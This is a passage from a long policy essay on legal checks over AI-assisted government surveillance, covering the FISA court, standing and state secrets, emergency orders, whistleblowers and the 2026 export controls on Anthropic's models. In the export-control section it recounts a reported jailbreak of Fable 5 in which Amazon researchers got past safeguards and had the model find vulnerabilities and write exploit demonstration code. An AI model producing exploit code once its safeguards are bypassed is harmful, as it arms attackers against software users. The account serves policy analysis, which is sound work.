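Klein (2026) defends this arrangement in *Review and Reform*, his testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. He argues that individual scrutiny makes sense for an American whom the government secretly accuses of working for a foreign state, but not for a foreigner abroad who has no Fourth Amendment rights. The number of targets also supports his position. If the FISC had needed to approve each of the nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, every judge would have had about 87 to consider each day.

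Court approval of the rules works as a check only if the court knows what happens under them. In 2011 the FISC's Judge John Bates learned that the NSA had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, because its equipment picked up some messages in bundles. The court had been approving the collection since 2008 without knowing this. Bates ruled that the NSA's procedures broke the statute and the Constitution, and the NSA changed them. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted substantially misdescribing a major programme.

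Language models could cause a similar misunderstanding. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* suggests that Congress ask whether the FISC has a full description of every AI system operating in the Section 702 programme. A judge who approved search rules on the assumption that an analyst would type in names may not know that a model now reads the results.

A court overseeing AI monitoring could combine the two kinds of approval. It would review the flagging rules once a year, and an agency would also need an individual order before looking further into an identified American's conversations. In the earlier example of a billion users, about 1,100 suspects remained after two rounds of review. Eleven judges could handle that many applications, and they would receive fewer because only some of the suspects would be American.

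### Hearings without an opponent

FISC judges normally hear only from the government, because telling the target about the hearing would defeat the purpose of the surveillance, so no opposing lawyer is there to look for mistakes in the application. In 2016 and 2017, four different judges approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, and an FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page. The inspector general then checked the files behind 25 other applications and found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in every one, although the department judged nearly all of these minor.

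Congress responded in 2024 with a law that, as Klein describes, requires applicants to swear to the facts they present and sends requests to extend surveillance back to the judge who first approved it. A designated lawyer must also scrutinise every application to monitor a US person. The law lets congressional leaders and the senior members of the intelligence and judiciary committees attend the court's hearings, but Klein says the executive branch's complicated procedures have made this difficult.

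The court can also appoint an outside lawyer or expert with a security clearance, known as an amicus curiae (friend of the court). Since 2015 it has normally had to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, and the 2024 law requires an amicus in each yearly review of Section 702. An amicus can argue that a flagging rule is too broad. But the amicus doesn't represent the target and can't speak to her, so can't tell the judge, for example, that she asked about ricin because she teaches toxicology. An amicus also has no right to appeal.

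The government's only real opponent in court, if it has one, is the company that holds the data. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that a company can challenge an order to hand over communications, that the FISC has 30 days to decide, and that a company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo challenged an earlier version of the law and lost in 2008, without seeing some of the secret evidence against its position. An AI developer could bring a similar case, but it would be defending its users' privacy at its own expense, and the users would probably never know about it.

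### Whether a judge could assess the science

Judges often decide whether a series of phone calls suggests drug dealing, and they can do this because they know roughly what innocent calls look like. Few of them know enough about freeze-drying bacteria to tell whether a question about it is innocent.

The closest precedent may be *Florida v. Harris* (2013), in which the Supreme Court considered when a sniffer dog's alert gives police probable cause to search a vehicle. It held that a judge can generally rely on a dog that has passed a proper test in a controlled setting, but that the defendant may challenge the test. Such a test is not enough for a weapons classifier, because the classifier may examine everyone's conversations, whereas police usually bring a dog to a car they have already stopped. The judge should therefore ask what share of the classifier's flags in real traffic turned out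 to be justified. In the earlier illustration, the share was about one in 1,100 at the first flag and one in 13 after human review. The Supreme Court has never put a percentage on probable cause, but one in 1,100 surely falls short.

A judge could also ask for a blind comparison. The agency would mix the suspect's prompts with 20 sets of prompts from researchers at licensed laboratories, and a biologist who didn't know which was which would try to pick out the dangerous one. If the biologist couldn't, the prompts alone would be weak evidence, and the judge could ask what else the agency knew about the suspect.

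Evidence about a training run is harder to interpret, since power readings and chip counts don't show what the model is for. An application based only on the size of the run would more easily justify questioning the company than searching it covertly. Evidence that the company had gathered unpublished data on making a virus spread, or had hidden the work from its own safety staff, would make a much stronger case for a covert search.

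The FISC can already appoint technical experts. It should choose them itself rather than rely on the agency's advisers. If the inspectors general set up a shared group of cleared experts, the court could use it too, and a judge could get an answer in hours. The experts should explain what else the evidence might mean and leave the judge to decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

### Emergencies

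When even a few hours is too long to wait for a court order, FISA lets the Attorney General approve emergency surveillance of a target before applying for one. The Attorney General must believe that the facts would justify an order, inform a judge at the time, and apply within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally can't use what it learned about US persons unless the information points to a threat of death or serious injury.

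These powers survived the lapse of Section 702. Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) explains that the expiry date covered one part of FISA, including the rules for targeting Americans abroad, and left individual orders and the original emergency provisions in force. An agency that finds a foreign scientist about to release a pathogen can therefore begin surveillance at once if he uses an American service.

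A judge's refusal after six days is much less useful to a person suspected by mistake than a refusal beforehand, because analysts have already read the conversations and can't forget them. An emergency rule for AI monitoring should require the agency to delete the data if the judge refuses, except anything that reveals a threat to life. The judge should also see how often the agency has claimed an emergency that year, because weekly claims would probably mean that it has too few staff.

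### Suing over secret monitoring

People who suspect that the government has monitored them illegally can sue, but must first show standing, meaning that the conduct they complain about has harmed them or is about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. They spoke regularly with people abroad whom the government was likely to target, and some had paid to travel and meet those people in person. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing. It reasoned that the government might not target these contacts, might use a different law to do so, might not get the FISC's approval, might fail to intercept anything, or might intercept only messages that didn't involve the plaintiffs. The Court didn't count the travel costs as harm, because the plaintiffs had chosen to spend the money.

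A virologist who feared that an agency was reading her chatbot conversations would face the same objection, but she might have a stronger case if the agency was reading every user's conversations. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenge the NSA's collection of phone records because a leaked order showed that the agency was collecting the records of all Verizon customers, including the ACLU. Similarly, each user of a chatbot service may have standing if a government acknowledges that it scans every conversation, but perhaps nobody does if it secretly selects some of them.

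Plaintiffs who establish standing can still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court established the privilege's modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash had asked for the accident report, and the Court, without reading the report, let the government withhold it. Decades later, a victim's daughter found a declassified copy, which described maintenance failures and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment on board.

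Direct proof of surveillance may not help a plaintiff either. In 2004 the government accidentally gave Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity, a secret document. The charity said the document showed that the NSA had wiretapped its lawyers. An appeals court ruled that the state secrets privilege prevented the charity from using the document, or even its lawyers' memories of it.

In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), three Muslim men in California claimed that an FBI informant had recorded them because of their religion. They argued that FISA's procedure for judges to examine secret evidence privately replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument because nothing in FISA's text displaces the privilege. Congress could therefore pass a law that displaces it. A law on AI monitoring could require judges to examine the log privately when a plaintiff has a plausible complaint,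 and to rule without publishing the details.

### Notice to defendants

Defendants have better prospects, because a prosecutor who wants to use evidence obtained or derived from FISA surveillance must notify them. In *Clapper* (2013), the government assured the Supreme Court that defendants would get this notice. But the Justice Department had never told a defendant that evidence came from Section 702, and it began doing so only later that year.

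The FBI arrested Agron Hasbajrami at a New York airport in 2011. He was notified of Section 702's role in his case only after he had pleaded guilty to supporting terrorists. Without that notice, no court would have considered in his case whether the FBI needed a warrant to search the collected data for his messages. He brought a challenge, and in a ruling made public in January 2025, the judge found that the FBI should have had a warrant but let prosecutors keep the evidence because agents had relied on the rules in good faith.

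Even a defendant who receives notice rarely sees the application behind the surveillance. If the Attorney General swears that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the papers privately. In 2014 a judge in Chicago ordered prosecutors to show them to lawyers for a man accused of trying to bomb a bar, but an appeals court reversed the order within months. Investigators may also avoid giving notice by finding the same evidence another way, for instance by having police stop a car that the investigators already know contains chemicals.

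People named in an ordinary criminal wiretap order generally learn about it within 90 days after the order ends, unless a judge agrees to a delay. AI monitoring could have a similar rule for people whom an agency has investigated and cleared. A judge would review each delay every year, and the agency would have to show that telling that particular person would still expose a source or method. The agency could reasonably withhold notice from someone who works for a foreign weapons programme, but it would struggle to justify withholding it from a pharmacist who had asked about dosage.

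### The export controls of June 2026

Courts may also have to review what officials do about a finding. The most important recent example concerns hacking, not WMD, and it began with a reported jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), not covert monitoring. But an agency could use the same powers if it secretly learned that a model was helping someone build a weapon.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners to use in defending software. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said the government knew about the release in advance and didn't object.

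On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got around the safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration that evening or the next morning. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or because the White House wanted feedback. She also relays a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The report didn't describe any evidence, and Anthropic said that the White House never raised it with the company.

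Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the jailbreak was narrow. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic didn't comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

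The letter set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, though it cited rules on technology that a foreign military's intelligence service might use. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power over emerging technologies in this way (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

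The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The security executive Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report.

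Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including a competitor's, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but an independent expert with Amazon's report could repeat the test in a day or two, and a judge who can't assess a jailbreak alone could order this.

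On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would make the department lift the order. They wanted answers by 26 June and offered to meet in a classified setting.

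Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and saying it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had a contract to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the order went beyond the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Unlike someone under covert monitoring, Legion knew that it had lost something and which official was responsible.

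The government lifted the controls before the court acted. Lau and colleagues recount that White House officials at first said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around its safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Legion had dropped its lawsuit by the end of July, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled on whether the order was legal.

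### What a court could have decided

A judge would first have had to decide whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because the user receives an answer and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, but it could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's legal theory plausible, since some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. However, he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the House thought existing law didn't cover such access.

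The theory would be stronger in a weapons case. Export law lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve WMD development, and the department has regularly done so for chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic relied on a different rule, but a later letter could rely on the WMD rule and give almost as little detail.

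Any challenger would also find it hard to win. US agencies usually have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, under which a court can cancel a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence, but section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the export statute from that Act. In 2022, a Chinese textile company challenging export restrictions based on alleged forced labour therefore had to argue that the department had broken a clear and mandatory legal limit. The appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Katsas, was not persuaded. Donohue (2026) finds that courts have generally become less willing to exempt national security agencies from ordinary procedure, but judges can't ignore an exemption that Congress wrote into law.

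The department's internal appeal wouldn't have helped much either. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, someone directly harmed by an action can appeal to the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler. He reports to Lutnick, who signed the letter. If the case reached a court, *§ 756.3 Judicial review of agency action* would let the government show classified evidence to the judge alone.

Kessler told a House committee in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require it. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the order was based on a phone call and said the department had evaluated the risk. When asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He didn't produce the evaluation, which a court would surely have wanted to read.

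Courts can act quickly when the law gives them grounds to. Earlier in 2026, as EFF describes, a judge issued a preliminary injunction against sanctions the Pentagon had imposed on Anthropic after the dispute over military use. But sometimes there is no order to challenge. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the White House's request, and a customer who lost access would have had trouble finding a government decision to sue over.

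### Limits for an emergency order

The government has a good case for acting before a hearing. A working jailbreak can fit into a single message and spread worldwide in an hour, while a public rule takes months. If officials explain the flaw in detail, they may teach others to use it. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico the export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. The case would be even stronger for biological weapons, because nobody can withdraw instructions that a user has already copied.

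All of this justifies a fast first decision, but not leaving it in force without giving reasons. The table compares the June order with rules that would still let officials act the same day.

| Part of the order | June 2026 | A better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A 90-minute deadline, according to the company | A written description of the problem, and time to propose a fix unless harm could follow within hours |
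| Reasons | Laws, but no facts about the danger | A public summary, with the evidence for cleared company staff and a judge |
| Scope | Every foreign national, everywhere | The narrowest measure likely to work, such as blocking one kind of answer |
| Length | Until further notice | 14 days, unless a judge extends it |
| Appeal | Inside the department, or a lawsuit with narrow grounds | A hearing before a judge within a week |
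| Lifting | No published test | A test that the order itself states |

The 14-day limit comes from ordinary federal courts, where a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side but must normally hold a hearing within 14 days to extend the order. Anthropic's 14 days would have ended on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented. The government would have had to show a judge why the public still couldn't use Fable 5, and it might have succeeded, since the new classifier may not have been ready.

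The judge should also be able to finish the case after officials lift the order. Otherwise a government can impose a poorly justified order, withdraw it before the hearing and do the same to another company a month later. Customers like Legion should be able to submit evidence about the damage the order causes, though giving each one a separate hearing would take too long.

War on the Rocks proposes a permanent AI security review agency, created by statute, with a standard process and proportionate remedies. The agency would build expertise that a judge lacks. Anthropic similarly wants Congress to create a process for blocking unsafe models, even though the company would be subject to it. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President could probably dismiss the agency's leaders, so a court would still need to review its orders.

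### Judges in Britain and Strasbourg

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires both a minister and a judge to approve the most intrusive surveillance. The minister must first conclude that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and one of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's judges must approve it before it takes effect. This "double lock" covers bulk interception as well as warrants against individuals. In an urgent case, the minister can act alone, but a judge must review the warrant within three working days. If the judge refuses to approve it, the warrant ends and the judge can order the agency to destroy what it collected.

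A minister answers to Parliament and can weigh diplomatic risks, while a judge has no political reason to approve a weak case. However, the judge applies the principles that courts use to review government decisions, and critics say a reluctant judge may therefore approve a warrant if the minister had reasonable grounds to sign it. The judge also hears only the government's side, as in the FISC. For AI monitoring, the double lock's main advantage over Section 702 is that a judge examines the purposes for which analysts may search bulk data gathered from abroad. In the United States, much of this data would fall under Executive Order 12333 and never reach a court.

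Britain also makes it easier for people who only suspect surveillance to complain. Anyone can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without proving that an agency monitored them, although they may have to show that something about their situation puts them at risk of being monitored. The tribunal can demand the agencies' files, examine them in secret and appoint a lawyer to help test the government's case. It can cancel warrants, order agencies to delete data and award compensation.

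Amnesty International's American branch lost in the US Supreme Court in 2013 because it couldn't prove that anyone had intercepted its messages. In 2015, by contrast, the British tribunal told Amnesty that GCHQ had intercepted some of its communications lawfully but kept them for longer than its rules allowed. Amnesty couldn't have proved this itself, because the evidence was only in GCHQ's files.

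Most complainants learn much less. If the tribunal finds nothing unlawful, it tells them only that it has made no decision in their favour, which could mean that nobody monitored them or that the monitoring was legal. This protects operations. A cleared biologist might reasonably want to know which it was, but she could at least be fairly confident that a judge had looked at her case.

Britain uses special advocates in some cases that involve secret evidence. These security-cleared lawyers see the evidence and argue for the person the court excludes, but they generally can't discuss it with that person after seeing it. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that people under strict anti-terrorism restrictions must still learn enough of the case against them to give their lawyers useful instructions. The United States could apply the same rule to an AI developer that receives an emergency order,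 by giving the evidence to the developer's cleared lawyer and giving its engineers a summary detailed enough to respond to.

The European Court of Human Rights has set standards for whole programmes. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats, but required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must approve the interception at the outset. The state must assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate, and someone independent must supervise the operation and review it afterwards. In the court's view, the intrusion grows at each stage, from the first automatic collection to an analyst reading an individual's messages.

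Britain's older law failed for three reasons: a minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, applications didn't describe the categories of search terms, and analysts didn't need prior internal approval for search terms linked to an individual. Applied to AI monitoring, the ruling would require an independent judge to see which subjects a classifier looks for, and an analyst to get separate approval before following one user's account. It wouldn't require the state to notify every user, because the court accepted that a tribunal can be an effective remedy if people can bring claims without proof that they were monitored.

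The campaigners brought their case in 2013, and the final judgment came almost eight years later. By then Parliament had replaced the law they were challenging.

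## Developers, whistleblowers and the press as checks

Inspectors, committees and judges depend on other people to tell them what to investigate. When an agency demands a user's conversations, the developer, a few of its employees and the agency's own staff know about the demand. None of them is officially responsible for checking the government, and most would take a personal or commercial risk by trying.

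### Secrecy surrogates

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020) that insiders like these can partly stand in for a public that can't see what the government is doing. The usual stand-ins are congressional committees, courts, and officials who leak or blow the whistle. Deeks finds them all weak and adds technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies. These can question a secret programme without exposing it, and the government has to listen as long as it needs their help.

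She argues that companies have a self-interested reason to ask whether a request is legal, because a company that helps with illegal surveillance may lose customers if the story leaks. Companies can also alert Congress. The chair of the House intelligence committee said in 2019 that he first learned of Russian attacks on three Senate campaigns when a Microsoft representative mentioned them at a conference.

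Deeks also suggests that a company might keep quiet because it fears losing contracts or early warnings about threats, or because some of its managers are former intelligence officers who trust their old colleagues. Her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, applies the argument to governments' own use of AI, where secrecy hides the programme and even the officials using the software can't fully explain its results. In Just Security, before the book appeared, she recommended relying on both traditional and newer overseers, and warned that neither would solve the problem alone.

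Companies have a mixed record as checks on government surveillance. Telegraph companies secretly gave messages to the NSA for decades. After the September 11 attacks, AT&T helped the NSA copy internet traffic in San Francisco, and much of what the public knows about this came from Mark Klein, a retired technician. Customers sued, but in 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity. Section 702 also protects companies from lawsuits for obeying an order, which gives them less reason to question it.

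An AI developer that receives a demand knows which account the agency wants and which law it cites. It usually doesn't know why the agency is interested, or whether the suspect turned out to have an innocent explanation, such as working as a pharmacist. It may also have a commercial incentive to report too many customers, because a wrongly reported customer may never find out, while a missed biological attack could destroy the company.

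### Anthropic's refusal and its price

In 2025 the Pentagon was using Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the word "lawful" didn't protect enough against surveillance, because agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that earlier on the day of Amodei's statement, the Pentagon's spokesman had said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance but wanted the broader "lawful" wording.

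Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. He threatened to exclude the company as a security risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

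The dispute also affected work with the nuclear agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the NNSA, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, told teams to pause work that used the company's models and sent the company stop-work orders. It isn't clear whether the orders covered nuclear safety testing, but a developer considering a refusal has to allow for the possibility that they did.

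The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the company's legal challenges had opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company didn't fit the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires an "adversary". In September, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, regardless of motive. The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of defence work, though the decision doesn't exclude it from the rest of the government.

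Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The court appears not to have decided by early December.

The California ruling also shows that Anthropic could limit the Pentagon's use of its models only by contract. It couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. If officials had broken the surveillance rule, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak, so most of its influence came before it signed.

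The government could also find another supplier. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal post by an OpenAI employee, describes a contract that prohibits domestic mass surveillance, including with purchased data. According to the post, the contract also lets OpenAI keep its own safeguards and engineers, and initially excludes work with the NSA. If this account is right, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI close to one it had rejected from Anthropic. In an internal memo that became public, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing how the Pentagon uses the models.

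### Who should set the limits

The government argues that elected officials should decide how the state uses AI. Hegseth wrote that the decision belonged to the President and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Voters cannot remove the head of Anthropic as they can a president. The Pentagon also feared that a supplier might interfere during an operation. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic had said officials would need to call the company for permission each time they wanted an exception to its limits.

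Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the government's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. He accepts that courts may review national security claims, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit majority also worried that an overly restricted model might stop working and cause a military operation to fail.

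This is a good argument against letting a company approve individual operations. Officials looking for someone about to release a pathogen shouldn't need a supplier's permission first. The argument is less persuasive against a limit written into the contract, because the government can read it before signing and choose another supplier. Amodei accepted that choice and offered to help with a handover. When surveillance is secret, the "elected officials" making the decision may in practice be a few appointees and their lawyers, and voters never see what they decide. Congress could address both sides' concerns by passing limits on domestic surveillance that apply to every agency and supplier.

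President Trump addressed the dispute on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant waivers for up to a year and must report them to two White House advisers, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

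The Council on Foreign Relations reads this as an instruction to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use. The text is less clear, since it doesn't mention contractual limits on lawful uses. A developer could argue that a contractual promise gives it no power to disable anything. But an agency could easily disagree, and few companies would risk their government business to test the argument. The memorandum also prohibits unlawful surveillance, a commitment that EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses as lip service.

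The government has leverage over companies beyond its contracts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the executive also controls chip export licences, much antitrust enforcement and the security approvals needed to sell to agencies. Companies may therefore do what officials want without being asked. The export controls placed on Anthropic's models in June, a week after the memorandum, probably made this more likely.

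### What a developer can do

A developer can cooperate with the government in some cases and still be a useful check. It can require a warrant or another formal legal demand before it hands over a user's conversations, except in a real emergency, and it can ask a court to narrow a demand that covers too many people. This creates a record even if the judge sides with the agency.

A developer can also challenge orders that forbid it to talk. The FBI can demand basic customer records with a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval and usually comes with a gag order. If the developer objects to the gag, the FBI must ask a court to uphold it within 30 days. Objecting takes little effort, so a developer could do it every time. To challenge other secrecy orders, it may have to sue. Microsoft did so in 2016, after receiving more than 2,500 such orders in 18 months, about two-thirds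 of them with no end date. It dropped the case in 2017, when the Justice Department told prosecutors that these orders should generally last no more than a year.

Published counts of requests are useful but limited. Deeks describes how technology companies went to court to win the right to publish figures on secret orders. They may publish only ranges, and the lowest range always starts at zero, so readers can't tell whether a small developer has received any orders. Twitter sued to publish exact figures and lost on appeal in 2023. These limits don't apply to referrals that a developer makes on its own initiative. It could publish exactly how many users it reported over suspected weapons work and how many of those reports came from an automatic flag, unless a small number would identify someone.

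A developer should also keep government safety testing separate from government requests for data. Testers can use accounts that contain no customer conversations, and requests about real users can go to the company's lawyers. The testing contract can prohibit officials from using their access to collect intelligence.

### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

The UN's experience in Iraq is a warning about mixing inspection with intelligence gathering. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid weapons and documents, so the inspectors needed help from intelligence agencies. They eventually used listening equipment themselves to find out what Iraqi officials were hiding.

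In 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that US intelligence had hidden equipment in the inspectors' remote monitoring system and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, often as an excuse to obstruct them, and the report gave other governments reason to believe the accusation.

The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned. Spying was only part of the reason, since Iraq had stopped cooperating before the reports appeared. But the scandal helped discredit UNSCOM, and the UN replaced it. Until inspectors returned in November 2002, foreign governments had much less evidence about what Iraq still had. The United States invaded in 2003, expecting to find weapons stockpiles that did not exist.

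Hans Blix, who led the replacement body, was willing to let governments tell inspectors where to look but didn't want inspectors to spy for governments. The arrangement for Anthropic's nuclear classifier was similar, in that the NNSA supplied the indicators and the company kept its users' conversations to itself.

Other arrangements could blur this distinction. NSPM-11 asks the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing developers, which may include red-teaming, sharing intelligence about threats and help with vetting staff. Each is reasonable alone, but the officials who test a model shouldn't also be seeking its users' data. A developer can't see what an agency does with test results, so an inspector general should check whether the testers have passed anything to colleagues who collect intelligence. If foreign customers decide that safety testing is a cover for spying, they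 may move to models that no one tests.

### Routes for employees

An employee who discovers abuse may have legal protection, but it depends on their employer and on what they found.

| Person and problem | Protected route | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agency employee who finds illegal monitoring | The inspector general, then the intelligence committees | Officials may delay the complaint, and the employee generally can't sue over retaliation |
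| Employee of an intelligence contractor | Much the same, since 2018 | The agency can stop using the contractor |
| Developer's safety employee in California who finds a catastrophic risk | A manager with power to act, the state attorney general or federal authorities | The law doesn't protect all staff |
| Developer's employee who sees a secret surveillance order | No clear route in AI law | Talking about the order may be illegal |

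Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld it on the advice of Justice Department lawyers. Congress received it within weeks, and the House later impeached Trump. Deeks calls this a success but notes that the process rarely works as intended. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year.

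Developers' staff had few specific protections until recently. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take away their shares if they refused. It stopped after the press reported the practice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a danger of catastrophe. Such dangers include expert-level help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Large developers must also let staff report anonymously within the company.

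SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so an employee who learns that a model can help someone make a nerve agent is much better protected than one who learns that the company is secretly passing conversations to an agency. Older California law protects workers who report suspected crimes to the authorities, but it doesn't entitle them to disclose classified information. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover AI workers nationwide and let them sue over retaliation, but it appears not to have become law. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but the act exempts systems used only for national security.

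Congress could close the largest gap by letting a developer's employee take a secret order to cleared staff at an inspector general's office or the intelligence committees without first asking the company or the agency. The staff would then find out whether the order was legal.

Automation could also leave fewer people to report wrongdoing. In a post, the OpenAI employee warns that AI agents could give a government a workforce that won't leak, blow the whistle or disobey an illegal order. Some of the staff who measured radiation at mosques questioned whether their work was legal. If a model chose the sites and analysed the results, perhaps nobody would see enough of the programme to question its legality.

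### The press

When the official routes fail, an employee may go to a journalist. *The New York Times* revealed President Bush's wiretapping programme in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Reporters also uncovered the radiation checks and the chip trackers. They don't need an agency's permission to investigate, and their stories can prompt Congress and the courts to act.

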